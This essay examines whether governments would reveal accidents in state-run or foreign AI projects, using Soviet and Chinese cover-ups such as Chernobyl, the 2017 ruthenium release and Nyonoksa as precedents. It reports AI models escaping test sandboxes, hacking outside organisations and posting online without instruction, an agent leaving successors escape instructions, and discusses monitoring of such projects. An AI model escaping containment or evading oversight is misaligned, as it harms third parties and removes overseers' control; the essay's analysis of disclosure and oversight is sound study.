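# Would governments reveal accidents in state-run or foreign AI projects? The record of state secrecy

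## What is being asked, and which AI projects does it concern?

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an accident or alarming finding that falls short of catastrophe and could move people to act if they learned of it. One came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that a model under test had escaped its sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from the outside world, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because of this disclosure, officials could act. On 3 August the leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee in the US House of Representatives called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data on the incident, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from that month.

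Governments have hidden accidents in programmes they considered vital, and they are coming to see AI as vital too. Would outsiders be warned of an accident in an AI project that a government owns, directs or classifies, or at a developer in another country?

The best-known historical cases come from the Soviet Union and China. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the government did not admit it for three decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Moscow made no announcement until after Sweden detected the fallout. In 2003 Chinese officials understated how far SARS, a new and dangerous respiratory disease, had spread in Beijing. Around the start of 2020 police in Wuhan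 reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues about the outbreak that became the Covid-19 pandemic. Democracies have also withheld information about accidents. In 1957 the British government held back the full inquiry report on a fire at its Windscale reactor, and in 1966 American officials were slow to admit that a bomber had lost a hydrogen bomb near the Spanish village of Palomares.

### Concealment, classification and ignorance

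Concealment means withholding or falsifying facts about an accident, whether or not a secrecy rule requires it. Classification means legally marking information as secret, with penalties for passing it on. The two overlap, but an officer who marks an accident report secret may be following the law, while a health official who blames a laboratory leak on bad meat is lying regardless of secrecy law.

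Failing to notice an accident is different from concealing it. Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that develops the Claude models, found three incidents in which its models had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to go back through its data. The remedy depends on the cause of the silence. Whistleblower protection can defeat concealment but doesn't help when nobody has noticed an accident. Better monitoring helps with that, but it doesn't stop an official who has read the logs from withholding them.

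### Who learns of a warning

It also matters who learns of an accident. A project's leaders can stop a training run, other governments can protect their own networks or press for a joint halt, and the public can demand inquiries and laws. Any one of these groups can learn of an accident without the others finding out.

Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Fable 5, a publicly released Anthropic model, because officials believed they had learned of a way round its safeguards. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* dates the export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, to 12–30 June. The officials offered no evidence or specifics, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Much of the detail remains classified or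 in dispute. The agencies thought they knew enough to act, but outsiders could not tell whether the incident was a sign of serious danger or a false alarm.

Even publishing an incident may not be enough to draw attention to it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had broken out of its sandbox and posted on public web pages without instruction. The account was deep in a 244-page technical document, and few people outside the field noticed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incidents got more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed that they mattered. That explanation rests on a handful of cases, and the essay acknowledges that OpenAI's incident may also have received attention because its model had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which made the incident more serious. But if a source's standing affects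 how much attention a warning gets, a leak from a secret project is at a disadvantage, because the people best placed to confirm it are keeping the project secret.

### Forms of state control in late 2026

Full nationalisation, in which a government takes over the ownership and running of an AI company, remains a proposal. Neither Washington nor Beijing has seized a frontier developer, meaning a company or body that builds the most capable models. The closest the United States has to an openly state-run project is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 to combine AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories for scientific research. Official descriptions liken its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but its content is far more ordinary. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), published by the Chinese technology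 site 虎嗅网, reports that in July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, in fields such as fusion and new materials, and that universities lead 168 of them. The mission does not aim to build a larger general-purpose model.

Soft nationalisation, meaning growing government control over private AI companies without a transfer of ownership, already exists. Its tools range from reporting duties to on-site government inspectors, board seats and a veto over large training runs. The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will first find out what the companies are doing, then gain a say over training runs and releases, and then draw the companies into classified development work and secure facilities. It predicts that outright seizure will become a serious option only if all this fails, or after a crisis.

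On that scale, the country is near the beginning, with parts of the later stages in place. An executive order of mid-2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, under classified testing and confidentiality protections. Officials and perhaps the developer would therefore learn of an alarming test result, but nobody else would unless one of them published it. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). By early December the companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord were promising outside auditors by the end of the year and an independent oversight committee that would meet by 31 January 2027,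 according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

Governments also use private companies' models for classified work. Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. Four American companies signed contracts of up to $200 million each with the Department of Defense in July 2025, Harris and Cho write, and by May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other firms in its classified systems. This is the least conspicuous of the arrangements and perhaps the most important for whether anyone would be warned of an accident. The developer is still a private company that publishes research and answers questions from the press, but those practices would not apply to an accident in a classified system.

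The remaining group is foreign developers under state influence, of which the Chinese ones matter most. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize its AI companies because it can already direct them through model registration, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Review calls this "state steering". It finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies openly use American models. The Review also lists a serious safety incident among the conditions that would push Beijing towards tighter control, just as a crisis might in Washington, and that control could keep later accidents secret.

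### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 made it clearer how far a government can press a company it does not own. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, after talks broke down, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government bar contractors from using a firm's products.

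Anthropic sued twice because the government had acted under two statutes. In August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic, calling one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following month, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

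Although none of this concerned an accident, it bears on disclosure because the California court thought the government was punishing the company for its public statements on AI policy. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief to the appeals court from seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to such a designation. A supplier that has seen this happen has a reason to hesitate before publishing a finding that would embarrass its largest customer. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, since Anthropic itself continued to speak out and sue.

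### The quarrel over ownership

There are now several calls for public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large ones. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he argues that the state should take the companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and sees its ownership as a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few owners should command it.

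In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects every form of government ownership, including equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that past state control of communications technology harmed competition, innovation and free speech. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

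This quarrel is mostly about power and money. There is little discussion of whether a state-owned company would report its accidents more or less readily than a private one, although Ackerman touches on this when he complains that almost nobody outside the companies can see what goes on inside them.

### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting silence has four premises, the last of which rests on the other three:

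1. States have hidden accidents in programmes that they regarded as strategic.
2. The causes of that hiding would be present in state AI work.
3. The channels that broke past secrecy would be weaker or slower for AI.
4. Warnings from state AI projects would therefore not surface in time.

A list of cover-ups shows that states sometimes hide accidents, but not how often they do. It omits accidents that states announced promptly and cannot include those that nobody has uncovered yet.

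The security measures a secret AI project would require could also keep accidents hidden. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes sealed buildings, computers cut off from outside networks, background checks that can take years, and constant monitoring of staff for odd behaviour. Few people would have access to more than one working area. These measures are meant to stop foreign spies from copying the model, but they would also stop an engineer from comparing a worrying result with colleagues in other areas or telling anyone outside. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on securing AI models, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. If he is right, many other people could still notice that something had gone wrong, but they would have less evidence of it.

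The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which looks much stronger for alarming findings than for escapes. Fallout drifts over borders and the victims of an epidemic turn up in hospitals, but a model that deceives its testers in a sealed data centre leaves no trace outside. An AI system that escapes may be easier to detect. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and outside security firms, rather than Anthropic, supplied the details. That was misuse of commercial products, so it is weak evidence about a sealed government project, but it suggests that damage to other people's computers leaves evidence they can find.

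The relevant measure of timing is the disclosure lag, the time from an accident to its first credible public report or to official admission. The first official announcement came days after the Chernobyl accident but decades after the one at Kyshtym. How soon an AI accident must be disclosed to count as "in time" depends on how fast the systems improve, and estimates of that differ widely. According to the Cairo Review, AI that can improve itself without human help may be less than a year away, although this threshold has no clear definition. On that timeline, a lag of two or three years would be as bad as permanent secrecy.

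Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The argument from precedent does rely on nuclear cases, but it requires only that officials behave similarly when an accident threatens a prized programme. Large differences between a reactor and a language model need not undermine it, except in the third premise, which is about the physical differences.

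### The case for a state project

Some people think a government project would be safer than the current competition between private companies, whose executives admit they are racing each other. Altman told OpenAI staff in October that the company could not risk losing ground to its rivals, according to a report by The Information, relayed by Inc. Russia. He also described a possible arrangement modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which the large developers would merge or work under one body that supplies models to member countries. A single project like this would have no domestic competitor, so it could more easily stop when a test went badly.

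Supervision might also improve. Savage Minds' *Big Tech and Democracy* argues that leaving AI to commercial firms shields matters of intelligence and military importance from democratic oversight. The business professor Kim Sung-jae, whose *Why we need a TVA for AI* takes the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority as its precedent, reports proposals for "golden shares" that would give governments a veto when public safety is at risk. The companies have not been especially candid either. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August cited reports of several internal warning signs before the July hack. One reportedly involved an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks with little human direction) that had left its successors instructions on how to escape.

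These are serious points, though a national project would still have foreign rivals, and states have long used rivalry as an excuse for secrecy. The larger difficulty is that a state project might keep its own leaders and a few legislators better informed than any company does today, yet tell the public and other governments nothing. That would bear out the defenders' case about safety inside the project without answering the sceptics' concern about everyone else. State involvement need not take that form. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan in which governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until 2040 and all AI research becomes public. No government has adopted anything like it, and the controls Washington has built since June rely on classified testing and an intelligence chief.

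## Does bad news reach the top of a secretive state?

The leaders of a state AI project can stop a dangerous training run only if somebody tells them it is dangerous. Chernobyl is a good test of whether somebody would, because researchers can use Soviet archives opened since 1991 to work out which officials knew about the reactor's faults, and when. Some bad news reached the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, late or in a softened form. Other warnings arrived quickly and accurately but led to little change.

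### What the operators did not know

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a large, water-cooled Soviet design with a graphite core. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, was responsible for the design. The Ministry of Power operated the plant.

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK reactor, in Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, one of the tubes that hold the uranium and its cooling water. Yet by May 1976 specialists working for the design ministry were discussing how to make the emergency shutdown faster, which suggests they knew the design was at fault. The people in charge of operating RBMK plants did not learn the real causes, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.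 It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg.

The second warning concerned the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. Most RBMK rods carried a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When operators raised a rod fully, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when a rod descended, it first replaced the water at the bottom of its channel with graphite, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully. If enough rods were fully raised, an emergency shutdown could begin with a surge in power.

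Engineers discovered this in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and at the same time in Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. They passed the news on, and the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the effect, promised to correct the rods and proposed a limit on how many operators could fully withdraw. But he never corrected the rods, and the plants never adopted the limit. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the matter was apparently forgotten because specialists widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

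The operating instructions did not warn of the danger. On the night of the accident, the crew had raised almost all the rods, and they triggered the emergency shutdown just before the power surged. The advisers thought the rods had probably contributed decisively to the accident, but they still severely criticized some of the operators' actions. Anatoly Dyatlov, who ran the fatal test, later disputed parts of their technical account in Nuclear Engineering International.

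In both cases the designers knew something that the operators, who worked for another ministry, did not. The false explanation of the Leningrad accident fits the definition of concealment. The rod flaw looks more like neglect, because Shteynberg's commission believed that the designers had never calculated its possible consequences and did not realise it could cause a disaster.

### The first reports to Moscow

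The explosion at Chernobyl wrecked the reactor. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported to Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary in charge of energy. Dolgikh told the Politburo that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The energy ministry's first written report said that the fire ended at 3.30 a.m., that the core was being cooled and that health officials considered an evacuation "unnecessary". Both accounts appear in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of translated documents.

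A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, left for the site that day. New information then persuaded Moscow that the accident was far worse than it had thought, and the leadership decided to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant. In a secret letter to the Central Committee, the journalist Vladimir Gubarev wrote that the radiation situation in the town had been clear within an hour, but that local officials were paralysed without orders from Moscow. The leaders who could have given those orders had received a false report. The first official public announcement came on 28 April, two days after the accident, when Sweden had already detected the fallout.

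Some of the false reassurance may have been sincere, because a frightened manager can more easily believe the best without good instruments. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986) records that in July Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, complained that the emergency services had not had enough dosimeters, which measure radiation doses.

### Why subordinates soften reports

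The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him what they think, so he cannot know how much support he has. Wintrobe was writing about loyalty, but the same reasoning applies to accidents. An official who reports an accident invites immediate punishment, which he could avoid by keeping quiet as long as nobody finds out.

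Chernobyl's managers already had a reason to think this way. In September 1982, a fuel channel in Unit 1 ruptured. Shcherbina told the leadership in 1986 that the energy ministry had removed the chief engineer and reprimanded the director, but had investigated poorly and never established the cause (Soviet Politburo, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, 1986). Managers elsewhere could see that an accident might end a career even if nobody learned from it.

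A ruler who wants the truth can look for it outside the chain of command. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) modelled this choice in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*. In their model, a ruler learns from free media how his officials are performing and can reward or punish them accordingly, which improves government. But the same media also inform citizens, who may turn against him. A ruler living on oil revenue depends less on competent officials, so he has less reason to take that risk.

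The model therefore predicts less press freedom where there is more oil. The data fit this prediction, and cover more than 100 countries over 15 years, according to Sonin's Moscow Times column, *Profit Is Good*. Even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries, media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially in non-democracies. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the researchers measured press freedom, not whether rulers heard about accidents. A ruler can also let newspapers expose a corrupt mayor while keeping them away from a nuclear programme. In July 1986, Gorbachev reminded the Politburo of a 1979 debate in the party journal *Kommunist* about building nuclear plants in densely populated areas. Afterwards, he said, "they gagged Academician Dollezhal", one of the designers of the RBMK reactor.

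### How quickly a warning fades

Suppose an engineer's warning must pass through five layers of management, and the official at each layer has an 80% chance of passing it on. If those decisions are independent, the chance that the leader hears the warning is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. No official in this chain is especially dishonest, since each passes on most warnings. Softening a warning has a similar cumulative effect. If each layer plays down the danger by a fifth, the report that reaches the leader describes an accident about a third as serious as the real one.

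A second channel helps, but how much depends on its length and whether it is independent of the first. The leader misses the warning only if both channels fail, so if they are independent, the chance of hearing it is one minus the product of their chances of failure. The figures below keep the probability at 0.8 for every layer.

| Arrangement | Chance that the leader hears |
|---|---|
| One chain of five layers | 33% |
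| Two chains that share their first four layers | 39% |
| Two separate chains of five layers | 55% |
| One chain of five layers and a separate one of two | 76% |

The second row resembles the case of an inspector who relies on the plant's own paperwork. The Soviet nuclear safety regulator was in much the same position until 1984, because it was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors. The last row is closer to the case of an inspector who visits the plant and reports almost directly to the leader. A separate channel may also make the original chain more reliable, because officials who expect the leader to find out anyway have less to gain by keeping quiet. If each layer became 90% reliable, the original chain alone would deliver the warning 59% of the time.

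The sums also show that a leader should take little comfort from silence. Suppose he puts the chance of a serious accident this year at 10%, and nobody ever raises a false alarm. Hearing nothing through the single chain of five should lower his estimate only to about 7%. If he also had the extra two-layer channel and heard nothing through either, his estimate should fall to under 3%.

Officials do not decide independently whether to report an accident. A very large accident is hard to hide at any level, while one that embarrasses a minister may make everyone below him afraid to report it. Secrecy also keeps out journalists and outside scientists, who might otherwise bring the news to the top. A secret project would have to replace them, for example with inspectors who have their own access to the evidence.

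### Two measured cases from China

Soviet documents show individual false reports, but not how common they were. Economists have found ways to measure this in China, in programmes where local officials had reason to make their figures look better.

In 2004 China's central government set out to cut accidental deaths by 2.5% a year. It gave each province "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, and officials who exceeded them hurt their chances of promotion. Twenty of the 31 provinces eventually adopted a policy of "no safety, no promotion", and by 2012 recorded accidental deaths had almost halved, according to The New York Times' *Grading Teachers by the Test*.

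*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) examined how the reported totals were distributed around the ceilings. Real accidents would not tend to stop just short of a limit set in Beijing, so in honest reports, totals slightly above a ceiling should be about as common as totals slightly below it. The paper instead found a sharp break at the ceiling for every category of death, which suggests that officials were adjusting the figures.

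The break doesn't show how much of the overall decline was false. Some of it may well have been real, and provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives recorded larger falls. But those provinces also had more officials who stood to gain from a low figure, so the reported totals alone can't show how much safety improved.

Air pollution data allow a better check, because machines took over the reporting. China began to automate its monitoring stations in the 2010s, and cities made the change on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a switch. New monitoring equipment doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution would point to faults in the earlier reports.

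Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automatic readings and stayed up. If the new readings were correct, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. The under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where people most needed accurate figures. Residents seem to have acted on the better information, as online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch.

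This is the strongest evidence that local reports can be systematically too favourable and that a direct channel can correct them. In an AI project, computers could similarly send records of what a model did straight to an overseer. Such records would help most with events that are easy to define, such as an unauthorised connection to an outside network. A person would still have to judge whether a model had deceived its testers, and that judgement could pass through the same layers of management as before.

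### The warnings that did arrive

The Soviet leadership had a second source of information in the KGB, the security service, which watched the Chernobyl plant from the design stage. On 19 December 1978 the head of its district office reported building violations there (Klockko, 1978, *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*). Two months later the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, warned the party's Central Committee that builders were departing from the design of Unit 2, which could lead to accidents. His memorandum, the KGB's *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979), included details as small as pillars up to 100 millimetres out of line. Andropov sent it "for purposes of information" and also told the Ukrainian party leadership.

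A Central Committee department wrote its own report in March, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986), although an editors' note to one edition of the KGB memorandum claims that the Central Committee filed the memorandum away. The KGB had not sent its warning through the Ministry of Power, but the ministry also replied. In the text reproduced in ibiblio's *Construction Flaws*, a deputy minister wrote that the station was "operating successfully" and that the ministry had ordered closer monitoring of construction at all nuclear sites.

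LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026) argues that the KGB was wrong to report to the party instead of the ministry or specialists. The 1979 exchange only partly supports this, since the ministry did hear of the defects. The party lacked an independent engineer who could check the ministry's answer.

The KGB also reported the 1982 accident in Unit 1 the day after it happened, and the authorities classified the information. In 1983 a Moscow KGB officer, Samoilov, wrote *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*. The government had statistics showing that Soviet power units had 1,042 emergency shutdowns between 1981 and 1985, 104 of them at Chernobyl. Yet Shcherbina found that the energy ministry's board had not discussed the safety of nuclear stations once since 1983.

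Andropov's warning concerned the construction of Unit 2, while Unit 4 exploded because of its reactor design and the way its crew ran a test, so the warning doesn't show that the KGB predicted the disaster. But the episode does show that the arithmetic above is incomplete, because it covers whether the leader hears the news and leaves out whether he acts on it. If he acts on only half of the warnings he receives, even the arrangement that informs him 76% of the time leads to action only 38% of the time.

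### What the Politburo knew and Vienna did not

By the summer of 1986 the leadership knew a good deal about the accident. On 3 July Shcherbina told the Politburo that the operators' mistakes were the main cause but that serious design flaws had made it far worse. He explained that the control rods could increase the reaction as they began to enter the core. He said that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" and that his experts expected an international inspection to "ostracize" the design.

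Seven weeks later, Soviet scientists presented the accident to foreign experts at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. They disclosed a great deal, including that the reaction tended to speed up as the cooling water turned to steam. But they left out the flaw in the control rods and attributed the accident to an improbable series of violations by the operators. A review from that year, *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences*, nevertheless called the presentation a "complete disclosure". The Soviet written report drew on the conclusions of the government commission, whose findings Shcherbina had given the Politburo.

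The Soviet experts also told the IAEA that normal procedures forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of thermal power, as the crew had done. No such rule had existed, and Shcherbina had described the limit to the Politburo in July as a new one. It is uncertain whether the experts lied or were confused, but the error made the operators look more to blame and the designers less. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible and repeated much of it in their first report. They later wrote that their account would have been different if they had known about the rods.

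Gorbachev had earlier urged the Politburo to inform the West and the socialist countries, some of which used Soviet reactors. But according to the National Security Archive, the July discussion shows that leaders were preoccupied with how the Soviet system would look abroad. They also kept health information secret at home. On 8 May the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation exposure for the population tenfold. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya argues that this is why hospitals soon began discharging patients in large numbers.

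Soviet experts first publicly acknowledged the rod effect in 1987, at another conference in Vienna, almost four years after engineers found it at Ignalina. Western analysts had already suggested it while trying to reconcile the published figures.

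## Can outsiders detect an accident that a state hides?

Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl without help from Soviet officials, but how much neighbouring countries could learn from radioactive dust has varied greatly between accidents.

### How fallout points to its source

A monitoring station pumps air through a filter that traps radioactive dust, and technicians then measure the gamma rays the dust emits. Each radioactive isotope, or variant of an element, emits gamma rays at its own energies, so the readings show which isotopes are present and in what amounts. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) reports that European laboratories can typically detect as little as 0.1 to 10 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air. At one microbecquerel, a single atom in each cubic metre decays about every eleven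 and a half days.

The mixture of isotopes indicates what kind of accident happened. A damaged reactor releases dozens at once, while a chemical plant that processes spent fuel may release only one or two. Meteorologists can use weather records to trace the air back from the station, which usually identifies a region rather than a precise site. A filter left in place for a week shows only that the cloud passed at some point that week.

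### Forsmark, April 1986

On the morning of 28 April 1986, radiation monitors at the gates of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant sounded an alarm. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) says it sounded as employees left the plant after crossing open ground, whereas the Kyiv Post says it sounded when the first person arrived that day, just before seven. The managers suspected a leak at the plant and evacuated about 600 workers, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl*. But radiation levels inside the reactor buildings were normal, and a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast soon reported high readings too.

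At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air samplers to check compliance with nuclear test bans. Its staff analysed a filter just taken from the Stockholm station, and the isotope proportions showed that a reactor had failed. The institute also received calculations every morning of where the air reaching its stations had come from. That day it had come from the direction of Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics, which ruled out Sweden's reactors and left five candidate sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl. The radiation protection authority had these conclusions by about one o'clock.

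Moscow first announced the accident later that day. Energia.gr's *How Sweden alerted the world about the danger of the Chernobyl disaster* says Forsmark played a crucial role in forcing the Soviet authorities to open up, and the timing supports this. But the fallout could show that a reactor had failed, not why, so Soviet experts could still omit the control rods from their account in Vienna.

### Ruthenium over Europe, 2017

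On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan found ruthenium-106 in the air and alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network through which laboratories in 22 countries exchange such readings. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported the same isotope that day, a Monday, when most laboratories in the network change their weekly filters. National authorities in several countries published notices within two days. The levels were harmless, but laboratories had not detected ruthenium-106 in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl.

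Masson and colleagues worked out the source largely from the near absence of other reactor products on the filters, which ruled out a reactor accident and suggested a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. A few stations also picked up traces of ruthenium-103. Its half-life is 39 days, against 372 for ruthenium-106, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days. When the stations detected it, ruthenium-103 was only about 0.027% as radioactive as ruthenium-106, which suggested that the fuel had left its reactor 530 to 590 days earlier.

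Russian officials suggested that a satellite's nuclear battery had burned up in the atmosphere. That would have left more ruthenium at high altitudes, but mountain stations recorded less than nearby stations lower down. The ruthenium-103 was also evidence against a satellite, because this isotope decays so quickly that hardly any would be left in one.

Romania's readings were the most useful for locating the source, because it took samples as often as every five hours and more than 30 of its sites detected the isotope. Several detected it simultaneously, so the cloud was already hundreds of kilometres wide and had probably come a long way. The researchers traced the air back from Zimnicea, which had the highest reading, and found that some of it had passed close to the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals on 25 or 26 September. France's radiation protection institute also used a computer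 model to test possible origins against the measurements, and the results also pointed to the southern Urals, according to *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*.

Nobody has admitted the release. The IAEA asked 43 countries for data and possible sources, and none declared an accident. Russia's weather service acknowledged on 21 November that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September, but Mayak immediately denied being the source. Its owner, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, argued in 2019 that a release as large as Masson and colleagues estimated would have set off alarms at the plant. It also said that an independent laboratory had tested 250 employees and found no excess exposure, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

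The soil evidence is mixed. A French non-governmental organisation took eight samples around Mayak in December 2017, but the authorities allowed it no closer than about 16 kilometres. Only one sample contained significant ruthenium-106. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, that sample came from the side of the plant where the cloud had probably gone. Masson and colleagues accept that the deposits were smaller than one might expect from such a large release, though so few samples could easily have missed the main deposit.

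Later work strengthened the case against Mayak. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) examined stable ruthenium, which doesn't decay, on a filter from Vienna. The ruthenium's composition matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, which Mayak routinely reprocesses, and did not match the production of weapons plutonium. The evidence that the release came from the southern Urals is strong, but the case for Mayak itself is more circumstantial because it rests partly on how few other plants could have released this material. The first public notices came within about nine days of the probable release, but there had been no official admission by June 2020, when the paper was published.

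### Nyonoksa, August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian weapons test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom employees. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to about 18 times its normal level. Two days later the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) announced that four of its stations had recorded an event coinciding with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The CTBTO's network has more than 300 stations worldwide for detecting secret nuclear tests. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk* explains that one of the four stations recorded ground vibrations and the other three recorded very low-frequency sound.

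Russia had acknowledged an accident, but it said much less about the weapon. Rosatom mentioned only "isotope power sources". According to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California used satellite images and ship movements to infer that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Kremlin's spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August. Airborne isotopes might have shown how the engine worked.

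The CTBTO had seven stations in Russia that could have detected them. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) reported that the CTBTO's simulation had the cloud reaching the station at Dubna on 10 August and the one at Kirov on 11 August. Both stopped sending data at about that time. By 13 August only two of the seven were still transmitting, according to Webb, although other reports counted four silent stations, not five. Two of the silent stations had resumed by 20 August and were sending their missing readings. Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems.

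*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, considers whether the failures were a coincidence. If each station is out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least five of seven are down at once is about six in a million. Stations that share a communications system can fail together, so the true chance of an innocent breakdown is much higher. But a shared fault would not explain why the first two stations failed just as the cloud was due. Russia's Defence Ministry also had a motive and the means to interfere, since it ran both the missile test and the stations, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019).

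Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute told reporters that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. He was right about the explosion, which stations had already recorded. What the cloud contained was easier to hide, because in the simulation the cloud reached almost no stations outside Russia in the first ten days. The best clue came in late August, when reports from Severodvinsk itself described short-lived fission products, which suggested that a reactor had exploded.

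### Kyshtym, 1957

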